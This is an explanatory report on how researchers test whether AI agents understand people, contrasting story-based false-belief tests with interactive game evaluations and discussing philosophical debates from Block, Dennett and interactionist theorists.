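# Testing whether AI agents understand the people they work with: live interaction compared with transcripts and predictions

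## Two ways to test an agent: watching people and acting with them

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes the effect of its action and adapts what it does next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition for agents that run on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Many such agents work alongside people, so researchers want to know how well an agent understands the person it is working with.

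Suppose an office assistant of this sort looks after a team's files. On Monday Maria saves a budget in the team folder. On Tuesday, while she is out, a colleague moves it to the archive. Someone asks the assistant where Maria will look for the budget, and it correctly answers that she will look in the team folder, because she doesn't know about the move. Then Maria comes back and writes that she is about to finish the budget. The assistant wishes her luck and offers to check her formulas, but never mentions that the file has moved.

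If the test consists of questions about Maria, this assistant answers them all correctly. This is a *spectator test*, in which the agent answers questions about people it does not interact with, usually based on a story or a transcript. An *interactive test* would reveal the omission, because the agent acts, a partner responds, and the agent's actions affect what happens next.

### The false-belief test

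Both kinds of test aim to measure what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and knowledge to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence behaviour. The term dates from 1978, when researchers asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. People use theirs every day. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who remarks that it's a bit hot in here. The listener, who is standing by a closed window, understands that the friend would like it open.

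The standard test is a short story, a format Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The child has to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. Sally didn't see the marble go into the box, so she believes it is still in the basket and will look there. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble is without considering what Sally believes. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could predict where Sally would look just from knowing where the marble was.

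A closely related test uses a misleading container. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. What does she think is in the bag?

### How language models came to pass story tests

In February 2023 the Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski published *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, which tested a series of language models on 40 stories of these two types. An early version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of the stories and a later one 70%. GPT-3.5 solved 93%, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) equates with the level of a nine-year-old. Nobody had trained the models for this, and Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

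The result did not hold up under small changes to the stories. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag in the popcorn story transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still completed the sentence about her belief with "chocolate", at a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a similar story, a man moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 answered that the man thought the cat was in the basket.

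The failures weren't uniform. With the transparent bag, a differently worded prompt about what Sam loves eating tipped the model towards popcorn (58%). But Ullman's argument doesn't depend on uniform failure. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because the one failure suggests that it had memorised answers. The text these models train on is full of stories like Sally's. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), citing Shapira and colleagues (2024) along with Ullman, describes the same worry that a model may answer from the structure and wording of a familiar kind of task without using the information about who knows what.

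Kosinski rebuilt his test in response to reviewers and critics. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each of the 40 tasks has eight scenarios. One contains the false belief. Three are controls in which Sam has no false belief, because she looks inside the bag first, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag holds. The other four are the same stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each scenario has one prompt about the actual contents and one about what Sam believes, and a model solves the task only if it gets all 16 prompts right. Under these rules GPT-3.5 fell to 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds.

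Some of the fall from 93% to 20% may come simply from requiring all sixteen prompts to be right. A model that got each prompt right 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all sixteen right only about 31% of the time. The stricter rule is still better, because a model that guessed between the two words would solve only one task in 65,536. In the one story that Kosinski works through in detail, the controls did expose a weakness. GPT-4 gave the right belief in more than 99% of completions when the label was correct or the cousin had called, but in 88.5% when Sam had looked into the bag, the control closest to Ullman's transparent one. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that the controls rule out simple tricks and ask for further tests to rule out associative learning.

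Strachan and colleagues ran a broader comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B and 1,907 people. All three models scored at ceiling on false belief, including on new stories that the researchers wrote so that no model could have memorised them. The GPT models again did badly on Ullman's altered stories, but so did a separate group of 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. This somewhat weakens Ullman's result, because people have a theory of mind and still made mistakes, and some of the mistakes may have more to do with overlooking what "transparent" implies than with misjudging Sam's beliefs.

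The same study includes a story test that misled in the other direction. Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people because it kept replying that the story didn't provide enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so its low score had come from reluctance to commit to an answer. LLaMA2-70B beat the human participants on the original question, but the follow-up suggested that it was merely biased towards answering "she didn't know".

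As of 2026, simple false-belief stories no longer separate good models from one another, and researchers now use harder material. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested nested beliefs ("I think that you believe that she knows") and found that GPT-4 performed at adult level overall and above it on inferences six layers deep. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) used 895 stories that also cover hints, persuasion and social blunders. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.7% of the questions correctly, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered between 54% and 74% correctly. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably score at least as high.

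*OmniToM* also includes a second task, in which the model has to list what each character believes. Bawatneh and colleagues found that some models answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowledge of an event that happened in her absence, so correct answers don't guarantee that a model has tracked who knows what. Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs and ninth at answering questions. The listing scores need some caution, because one language model wrote the reference lists and another judged the matches. Changing the judge raised the scores by 14 to 19 points, though it hardly changed the order of the models.

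### Three sources of evidence

Evidence that an agent understands people comes from predictions, from transcripts or from live interaction.

All the story tests collect predictions. The agent reads about somebody and says what that person believes or will do, and the tester compares the answer with a key or with what the person really did. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and every agent faces the same questions. They also give the agent a lot of help. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, warn that success as a reader need not carry over to interaction, partly because stories supply facts about people that a participant may not have. In the office example, a story would state that Maria was out on Tuesday, while a working assistant would have to gather that from a calendar. A story test would also ask where Maria will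 look, which tells the agent that her belief matters, but nobody asks the assistant that question in the office.

To judge a transcript, a person or another language model reads a finished conversation and rates how well the agent understood what the other side knew or wanted. A judge could notice that the assistant failed to mention the archive, but can only guess what Maria would have done if the assistant had mentioned it, because that isn't in the transcript.

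In live interaction, the tester looks at the results of the agent's actions with a partner, such as whether the pair finish the job or what the partner decides. Psychologists have long used similar tests with people. In the *director task*, which Aoshima and Akiyama describe, a participant follows instructions from someone who sees the scene from a different position, and has to allow for what that person can see.

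The game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* is a very small example for language models. Two models each get a profession and the same list of four words. One word fits the first player's profession, one fits the second's, one loosely fits both, and one is a common word that fits neither. The models have to pick the same word without communicating. In one condition, only the first player learns the other's profession, and both players know this. The sensible choice for both is then the word that fits the second player's profession, because the second player can't know which word fits the first's.

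Most of the 14 models that Rocca and colleagues tested met on that word in 20–30% of games, compared with about 6% for two players picking at random. Usually the better-informed player failed to allow for what the other didn't know, roughly as the assistant did with Maria. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time, but it was the only frontier model in the set and most of the others were small, so the gap may reflect model size more than language models in general. The game also lasts a single move, so neither player can react to the other.

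### What the two scores average over

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, write the two ways of scoring as formulas. For a spectator test with N questions it is ordinary accuracy:

accuracy = (number of questions answered correctly) / N

For an interactive test, in slightly simplified notation:

score(A, T) = E[ w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ], where the dialogue D comes from P(D | A, H, T)

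A is the agent, H is the human partner and T is the task. The dialogue has n turns, and sₜ is the mark for the dialogue up to turn t, which may combine several marks, such as those for clarity and empathy. The weights w add up to 1, so a tester who cares only about the outcome can put all the weight on the last turn. E is the expected value, which is the average over all possible dialogues, with more likely ones counting for more. Testers can't compute this average exactly, so in practice they run the agent many times and take the mean.

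The most important difference between the two formulas is that P(D | A, H, T) depends on the agent, A. The accuracy formula uses N questions that are fixed in advance and are the same for every agent. In the interactive formula, the probability of each dialogue depends on the agent, so the agent partly creates the data on which testers judge it. Suppose two assistants both predict that Maria will look in the team folder. If one stays silent and the other tells her the file isn't there, the rest of the first dialogue will be about a missing file, while the second can move on to the budget.

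The assistant that speaks up makes its own prediction false, because Maria now goes straight to the archive. A tester who scored both assistants on how well they predicted Maria's behaviour would give the helpful one a lower score.

Interaction also makes scores harder to interpret. Two agents no longer face the same test, and an agent that steers its partner towards easy topics gets easier dialogues. An agent can also score poorly for reasons unrelated to the partner. Some of the tasks that Gong and colleagues use are mathematics problems that an agent and a user work on together, and the agent may understand the user well but get the algebra wrong. These problems don't justify relying on accuracy alone, since Gong and colleagues also found that techniques that raise story-test scores do not reliably help in interaction.

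### Who plays the partner

An interactive test needs somebody for the agent to act with, and the choice of partner decides how much the tester can control.

A *person* is the partner that ultimately matters, and the only one who can report whether the agent helped. People are also slow and expensive to test with, and each reacts differently. Gong and colleagues recruited 100 people. Each talked with several versions of a model for three rounds about a problem that mattered to them, such as trouble at work, and ranked the replies.

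A *simulated user* is a language model told to play the part of a person. Testers use simulated users to run far more conversations than they could pay people for, and to test every agent with the same kind of user. These advantages don't establish how closely a simulated user behaves like a real person.

A *scripted partner* is a program that follows fixed rules, so the tester knows the right response to it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had language models and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs with three depths of reasoning, from one whose rules ignore its opponent's thinking to one whose rules assume that its opponent is tracking it. Each player played 40 rounds against each program. The human players believed they were playing another person.

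## What understanding a person could add to predicting one

The office assistant could predict where Maria would look for her budget, but it still let her look there. Perhaps it had learned where people look for their files, but not that a colleague can change where they look by telling them something. Or perhaps it knew both and never connected them. "Understanding someone" covers several abilities, and the assistant clearly had one of them, so it helps to define them separately.

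*Predicting behaviour as it occurs* means giving the right probability that a person will show behaviour B, given observable cues C, while everybody carries on as usual. This probability is written P(B | C).

*Predicting how behaviour would change if one acted on the person* means giving the right probability for what she would do after each action one might take. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, writes this as P(B | C, do(A)). The "do" means that action A happens because the agent chose it, regardless of what normally causes it.

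*Explaining behaviour by reasons* means naming the beliefs and wants that led a person to act and that make the act sensible from her point of view. For example, Maria opened the team folder because she wanted to finish the budget and thought it was there. Psychologists test this ability with the *strange stories* task, in which children explain why a character did something such as bluff or speak sarcastically.

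A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A shopkeeper can know from experience that a sale ending at midnight brings in customers, but not know why. A historian can explain why a general retreated even if they had no way to predict it.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use two terms that fit the division between predicting and understanding a person. *Associative theory of mind* is a learned mapping from cues about a person to their likely behaviour, which is enough to predict behaviour as it occurs. *Causal theory of mind* is an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour. It also makes it possible to predict how behaviour would change if a belief or want changed, and to explain why the person acted. Moore and colleagues point out that someone can pass the Sally test without thinking about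 beliefs, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

### Harold and the food truck

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives an example of why the difference between understanding and predicting a person matters to anyone who wants to help them. Harold buys his lunch from a food truck. He sees it in the north lot in the morning, but it later moves to the south lot. His friend Grace, who knows both facts, predicts that he will go north. She may have worked out what he believes and combined that with what he wants, or she may just have noticed over the years that he goes to the last place he saw the truck.

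Now suppose Grace wants Harold to get his lunch, and he uses the building's south door only when the truck is in the south lot. If he uses that door, it is an excellent sign that he is heading south. But if Grace urges him to use it today, he will walk out and turn north, because he still thinks the truck is to the north. If she gets him to look out of a south window instead, he will see the truck and go south. Using the door predicts where Harold goes but doesn't influence it, while looking out of the window does influence it, and a purely associative learner has no way to tell the difference.

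Something that only weakly predicts an outcome can also be a good way to bring it about. Grace might want Harold to find the truck without tipping off their officemate Luke. If she knows that Harold wants a T-shirt and Luke doesn't, she could announce that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. People don't normally find Lebanese food by looking for free T-shirts, so past observations would hardly suggest this plan. Grace can think of it because she knows how a new belief would combine with what each of them wants.

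*How to Change a Mind* argues that because beliefs and wants jointly cause action, getting someone to act requires both, while removing either is enough to stop them. Grace can keep Harold from walking to the north lot by telling him the truck has moved or by giving him a sandwich. But if he has already eaten, telling him the truck is in the south lot won't make him go there. The study reports that adults and children use this structure when they try to change other people's behaviour.

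Influencing people doesn't require a causal model, though. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may come to use it more often around him without thinking about his mind. Ho and colleagues call this a habit. *Model-free reinforcement learning* works this way, with the learner repeating whatever earned a reward before. Habits handle familiar situations with little computation, but they persist when the learner no longer wants the result, because they don't involve predicting what the action will lead to.

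Ho and colleagues think people use all these methods, and fall back on the causal model mainly when a goal or an obstacle is new. Planning with such a model is slow because the planner has to search for actions that lead to otherwise unlikely events, then compare those actions. Moore and colleagues likewise found that people in their persuasion experiments relied less on reasoning about mental states as the conversations became more natural. So people, like an AI agent, may handle ordinary exchanges by association. The difference between the agent and people should show up in situations new to both.

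### A forecast that gives bad advice

A good forecast can differ greatly from good advice. In an invented example, an agent learns from a warehouse log of 1,000 episodes in which someone walked towards a hazard, such as a wet patch of floor. A supervisor could tell which people hadn't noticed the hazard and warned most of them.

| What the person had seen | Warned? | People | Accidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
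| Had not seen the hazard | yes | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Had not seen the hazard | no | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Had seen the hazard | no | 900 | 45 | 5% |

Among people who had not seen the hazard, a warning cut the risk of an accident from 80% to 30%. But if the log records only warnings and accidents, not what people had seen, the two unwarned groups merge into one, with an accident rate of 6.6% (61 of 920 people). The rate among warned people is still 30%.

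A predictor fitted to this log forecasts an accident with probability 30% after a warning and 6.6% without one. These forecasts will be right on new episodes in the same warehouse with the same supervisor, and nobody could do better from those two columns. But if the agent uses them to decide whether to warn people, it will conclude that warnings are dangerous and give none. The 80 people whom the supervisor used to warn will then have 64 accidents instead of 24, and the total will rise from 85 to 125. The 6.6% forecast for unwarned people will also be wrong, because their accident rate will now be 12.5%.

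The trouble is that the supervisor warned people because they hadn't seen the hazard. In the log, a warning is therefore a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. Statisticians call this *confounding*. To find the effect of a warning, one has to work out the risk separately for people who had and hadn't seen the hazard, and then weight each group by its share of everybody:

P(accident | do(no warning)) = 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5%

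P(accident | do(warning)) = 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 7.5%

The second line assumes that a warning makes no difference to someone who has already seen the hazard. The log has no data to test this, because the supervisor never warned anyone in that group. Both lines also assume that, among the people who hadn't seen the hazard, the supervisor chose whom to warn more or less at random. If he warned the most careless ones first, the comparison of 30% with 80% would understate how much warnings help.

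Adding a column to the log for what each person had seen solves the problem. The same fitting method would then compare 30% with 80% and recommend warning people who haven't noticed. The method needs no theory of mind to do this, but whoever designed the log had to realise that what people see matters.

It also disappears if the agent can experiment. Suppose the agent tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to warn. Over many episodes, the warned and unwarned groups will contain nearly the same share of people who hadn't seen the hazard, and their rates will approach 7.5% and 12.5%. The agent learns that warnings help, even though it has no record of what anyone saw. But it learns only the average effect of five points, which combines fifty points for one person in ten with nothing for the others. If people start to ignore an agent that warns them constantly, it needs to know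 whom to warn, so it has to find out what each person has seen.

An agent can run experiments of this kind only if it works with people rather than just reading about them. A language model trained on text could still avoid the warehouse trap, because novels, accident reports and advice columns often mention that somebody hadn't noticed the step, and so record at least some of what people knew. Tests are needed to find out how much of this a model picks up and uses.

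### The behaviour-rule objection

Animal researchers have argued for decades about what a correct prediction shows. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, examined an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food that an experimenter hides in one of two cups. The subordinate goes for the food more often when the dominant didn't see where it was hidden. This seems to show that the subordinate understands that seeing leads to knowing.

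Povinelli and Vonk think the conclusion doesn't follow. Step by step, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Any animal that attributes knowledge to another has to do so on the basis of something it can observe, for instance that the dominant faced the food.
2. So wherever an animal could reason "he faced the food, so he saw it, so he knows where it is, so he will go for it", it could also use the shorter rule "he faced the food, so he will go for it".
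3. The long version and the short rule lead to the same prediction.
4. A correct prediction therefore can't show that the animal attributed knowledge.

More controls don't help if they rely on familiar behaviour. In one control, a dominant animal called Joe watches the food being hidden, but a different dominant, Mary, comes to compete for it. Subordinates are bolder with Mary, which could be because they reason that she doesn't know where the food is or because they follow the rule "Joe was present and facing the food, Mary wasn't". Povinelli and Vonk expect that "control will chase control" without ever settling which explanation is right. They suggest instead using a cue whose meaning the animal could only know from its own experience, such as which of two buckets it can see through when wearing it.

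Kosinski's rebuilt false-belief tasks for language models face the same difficulty. His controls detect a model that always answers with the label on the bag, but a model could still pass by using one rule for characters who look inside the bag and another for characters who get a phone call about it. Language models are also trained on descriptions of far more human behaviour than a chimpanzee could watch, so they have had more opportunity to learn such rules.

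The usual reply is that one idea of "knowing" is simpler than a long list of rules. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes Andrew Whiten's version of this reply, the "intervening variable" proposal, as the closest thing to a criterion both sides could accept. Suppose there are five ways to learn where food is and four things an animal might do once it knows. An animal with a separate rule for each combination would need twenty rules. If any of the five ways instead leads to a single state, and that state can lead to any of the four actions, the animal needs only nine links. If it gets all twenty combinations right after seeing only a few of them, the single state becomes the better explanation.

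Povinelli and Vonk accept that data of this kind are conceivable, but deny that chimpanzee research had produced any. They think chimpanzees form general categories such as "threat display" and predict from those, rather than learning each link separately, so the state in the middle might be a category of behaviour. An animal that attributes knowledge would need such categories too, to know when to attribute it, so by their count the mental-state account assumes more than the behavioural one.

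The two sides never really agreed. Call and Tomasello, quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, answered that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, though probably not one that includes an understanding of false beliefs. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling...*, went further than the earlier paper and noted that researchers don't even agree on what it would mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state. Researchers can at least ask a language model for reasons, but a model can also learn from text which reasons people usually give.

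### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no set of outward responses, however complete, could prove intelligence. His argument goes further than the behaviour-rule objection, which leaves open that some richer set of predictions might prove understanding.

Block's argument uses an imaginary machine. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers lists all the ones in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. The visitor answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. A two-hour conversation would require a longer list but the same method.

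Block imagines a machine that can respond sensibly to anything a visitor types. It only searches a list, and its programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so we can't judge how good he is at chess from his play, even though it is brilliant.

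Block's argument also applies to understanding people. If the assistant had a table listing every possible history between it and Maria, every remark it could make next, and how she would respond, its predictions would be perfect. Its advice would be perfect too, because the table covers the effects of its own remarks. If Block is right, the assistant would still understand nothing about Maria.

Nobody could build such a table, however. Even if a person had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, thirty turns would give 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he wants to refute a definition. But the table's size is useful evidence for someone testing a real system, because an agent that responds well to a wide range of new situations can't have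 stored every answer and must be computing them somehow.

Block also doesn't require intelligence to work the way it does in people. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His machine lacks a certain richness of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, though he admits he can't say exactly what this richness is. So his argument shows that a language model's answers alone can't strictly prove that it understands people, but not that it fails to understand them.

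### Is there anything left to understand?

Some philosophers think this asks for too much. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), a collection of essays, Daniel Dennett starts from the way we all predict other people. We treat a person as rational, work out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expect her to act on those beliefs to get what she wants. Dennett holds that anything really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that no further inner fact makes those beliefs genuine.

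On Dennett's view, the assistant believes that Maria doesn't know about the move if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing it has that belief. It doesn't matter that engineers would find only numbers inside the assistant, since surgeons find only neurons inside people. The assistant in the office example still does badly by this standard. If it believed Maria was unaware and wanted to help her, we would expect it to tell her, and it didn't.

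Dennett doesn't treat all successful prediction as understanding. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. He thinks they would miss a real pattern if they never saw people as having beliefs and desires. They couldn't see, for example, that a phone call, a letter and a nod can all lead to the same meeting.

Another reply to Block starts from the idea that knowing causes means knowing what would happen if one intervened. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, developed a similar account of explanation, in which a good explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose an agent could correctly predict how Maria would respond to anything anyone might do to her, including anything that changed her beliefs or wants. It would know when to warn her, what would reassure her and which promises she would keep. It is hard to name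 anything useful that a close friend would know and this agent wouldn't.

Understanding a person could add a grasp of her reasons. In the food-truck story, Harold eventually finds out that there were no T-shirts. He wants to understand why Grace lied, because whether he forgives her depends on whether he thinks she did it to help him or to play a prank. Ho and colleagues treat such moral judgments as another use of theory of mind, besides prediction and planning. A defender of the intervention view can answer that "she lied to help me" is a set of claims about what would have happened otherwise. For instance, Grace wouldn't have lied if Harold had already known where the truck was. On this answer, explaining what someone did and predicting what she will do are one ability, as long as the agent can also predict the effects of changing Grace's beliefs and wants.

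Block's table is a harder case because it gives the right response to every intervention. A defender has to say either that the table understands Maria or that understanding requires the correct responses to come from something more compact than a list. A defender who gives the second answer concedes Block's point that how the responses are produced matters.

For actual agents, much of this dispute depends on the word "every". A tester can try only a few interventions and has to guess how the agent would handle the others. Ho and colleagues note that Grace may know from experience how Harold reacts when the truck isn't there, but not how he would react to finding a gorilla, or his grandmother, in its place. Coping with cases so unlike its past experience is better evidence that an agent has a causal model than coping with a thousand familiar ones. Block and his opponents could both accept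 that, although they would describe the agent differently.

### The claim that understanding begins in interaction

A group of philosophers and psychologists called *interactionists* reject the assumption, made so far in this report, that understanding is something an agent has in its head and then applies to other people. In *Toward a second-person neuroscience* (2013), Schilbach and colleagues argued that social cognition is fundamentally different when we interact with people than when we merely observe them. If so, a spectator test may measure a different ability from the one people use with each other.

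*The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research* (Overgaard and Michael, 2015) traces this movement to a 2001 proposal by Shaun Gallagher. Gallagher objected to the two standard accounts of how people understand each other. According to *theory theory*, we apply general knowledge about minds, such as that people who suffer an injustice tend to be angry. According to *simulation theory*, we imagine ourselves in the other person's place and attribute to them what we would feel. Gallagher thinks we usually need neither. In his view, we see that an acquaintance is angry from her flushed, frowning face, just as we see our own car in the driveway without first seeing a red shape and working out what it is.

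If he is right, the behaviour-rule objection rests on a false contrast, at least for emotions and simple intentions, because observable behaviour already makes those mental states visible. This is much less plausible for beliefs, since nobody can see in Maria's face that she thinks the budget is in the team folder.

Interactionists also point out that much of social life depends on rules and roles. On a busy road, we expect other drivers to keep to the correct side because drivers are supposed to, and we don't wonder what they are thinking. In *Participatory sense-making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) make the more radical claim that an interaction can take on a form of autonomy, so that meaning arises between the participants. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may keep stepping to the same side. Neither wants this, and we can't explain it by looking at either person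 alone.

In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) distinguish three roles that interaction could play in how people understand each other. It is *contextual* if changes in it affect how well they understand each other. It is *enabling* if they couldn't understand each other without it. It is *constitutive* if it is itself part of the process of understanding, as both people's movements are part of a handshake. They argue that interaction can "complement and even replace individual mechanisms".

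Critics accept much of this but reject the constitutive claim. Overgaard and Michael point out that the standard accounts' supporters already give interaction an important role in development. Children with siblings tend to understand beliefs earlier, and a theory theorist can say that siblings give them more to learn from. On this view, interaction is a way to acquire understanding, which a person can then use when only watching others. Schönherr (2016) argues that the constitutive view offers no plausible alternative to attributing beliefs and desires, and that people use the same mechanisms to understand partners and third parties. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that the three roles are not clearly distinct.

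The evidence from spectators supports the critics. Most children aged five and over pass the false-belief test as onlookers, so understanding someone can't always require interacting with them at the time. Taking part often helps, and young children do better on interactive versions of the test, but it doesn't help with everything. People recognise joy and anger more easily in a face that looks straight at them, and fear and sadness more easily in one that looks away.

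The meaning of an AI agent's spectator score depends on whether the enabling or the constitutive view is right. If interaction only enables understanding, a model might have gained some understanding from records of other people's conversations, and a story test could detect it. On the constitutive view, interaction is part of understanding, so a story test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. Neither view implies that the participant always understands more than the spectator. Overgaard and Michael remark that a bystander to a heated argument may notice that one person is sad before the other person arguing does.

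## Predicting a partner and responding to that partner

An agent can predict its partner's behavior correctly and then fail to act on that prediction, as the office assistant did with Maria. Testers can check for this failure without defining understanding. They ask the agent what its partner will do next and compare the answer with what the agent itself does.

Researchers who study people usually skip this comparison. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can only win consistently by spotting patterns in the opponent's moves, so *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) treats people's results as a direct sign of how well they predict. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can't assume this link between results and prediction in language models. A model may explain its choice convincingly even though the explanation has little to do with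 how it chose. Similarly, its prediction of a partner's move may have no influence on the move it makes.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict a partner *literal theory of mind*. If the partner makes the moves a₁ to a_T over T rounds and the agent predicts â₁ to â_T, the agent's error is:

literal error = D( φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T) )

Here φ selects what the tester wants predicted, which could be the moves themselves or the goals and beliefs behind them, and D measures how far the prediction is from the truth. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of moves the agent predicted incorrectly. The definition also covers the false-belief stories, where the agent has to predict Sally's belief.

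*Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt to a partner during the interaction by responding rationally to what that partner does. Riemer and colleagues measure it by *regret*:

regret = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

In this formula, rₜ is the reward the agent earned in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward the best possible strategy against the same partner would have earned. Dividing by T gives the regret per round, which all the figures below use. An agent with zero regret earned as much as the best possible strategy would have.

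A third measure connects the other two. It is the regret of a hypothetical, perfectly rational player who knows the payoffs and fully trusts the agent's predictions. This regret shows how well the agent could have done with the predictions it made. If it is low and the agent's own regret is high, the agent predicted its partner well but responded poorly to its own prediction.

Other researchers use the terms differently. *DialToM* (2026) calls a test functional if the model must predict behaviour in a story. By Riemer's definition, such a test is literal because the model only predicts.

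### A partner that always plays Rock

A win in rock-paper-scissors earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner plays Rock in all 100 rounds, Paper earns 1 point every round. A player who picks at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0 points and has a regret of 1.0 a round compared with always playing Paper. Random play is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, so no opponent can exploit it, but it also gains nothing from an opponent's predictable moves.

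Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves in this situation. But its regret was 0.971, so it earned about 3 of a possible 100 points, roughly what random play would earn. The imaginary rational player with the same predictions would have had a regret of only 0.048.

The model's predictions were wrong in 3.2% of rounds, which explains the last figure. If the model wrongly predicted Scissors, the rational player would play Rock and tie, scoring 1 point less than a win. If it wrongly predicted Paper, the rational player would play Scissors and lose, scoring 2 points less. An error loses 1.5 points on average, and 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048. The other rock-paper-scissors results fit this formula too, so in this game the third measure is the error rate converted into points. It adds more information in games where some wrong predictions lose many more points than others.

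Riemer and colleagues ran two further games. In the *Battle of the Sexes*, players earn points only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one. A player earns 10 points if they match on the option that player prefers and 7 if they match on the other. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player earns 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other player earns nothing. Each model played at least 30 series of 100 rounds with partners that were short programs. A fixed partner always played the same move. A *tit-for-tat* partner copied the model's previous move in two of the games, and in rock-paper-scissors it played the move that would have beaten it.

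The researchers also ran a simple tabular learner for comparison. It keeps a table of how much reward each move has earned after each combination of moves in the previous round. It is not given the payoffs. Its reward estimates for untried moves start high, so it tries every move and then settles on the best. A second table predicts the partner's moves only by counting what the partner has done before. The table below gives results against fixed partners in rock-paper-scissors.

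| Player | Moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B, completing text | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, completing text | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, answering questions | 59.6% | 0.606 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3 70B, answering questions | 72.4% | 0.414 | 0.444 |
| Llama-3 70B, reasoning step by step | 39.3% | 0.911 | 0.213 |
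| Mistral Large 2, answering questions | 91.1% | 0.133 | 0.181 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

These are all open models from 2023 to early 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. The Llama-2 chat models predicted worse than the base models and had slightly lower regret at all three sizes, but the margins of error overlap.

### The wording of the question

The table also suggests that the gap between prediction and play depends a lot on how the researchers asked. To get a prediction from Llama-2, they gave it a written record of the game, with one sentence per round, that stopped just before the partner's latest move. They then checked which next move the model gave the highest probability. After fifty sentences that end in Rock, a model trained to continue text will naturally end the fifty-first the same way. The researchers asked for the model's own move in a question-and-answer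 format instead, so the two tests differed in form as well as content.

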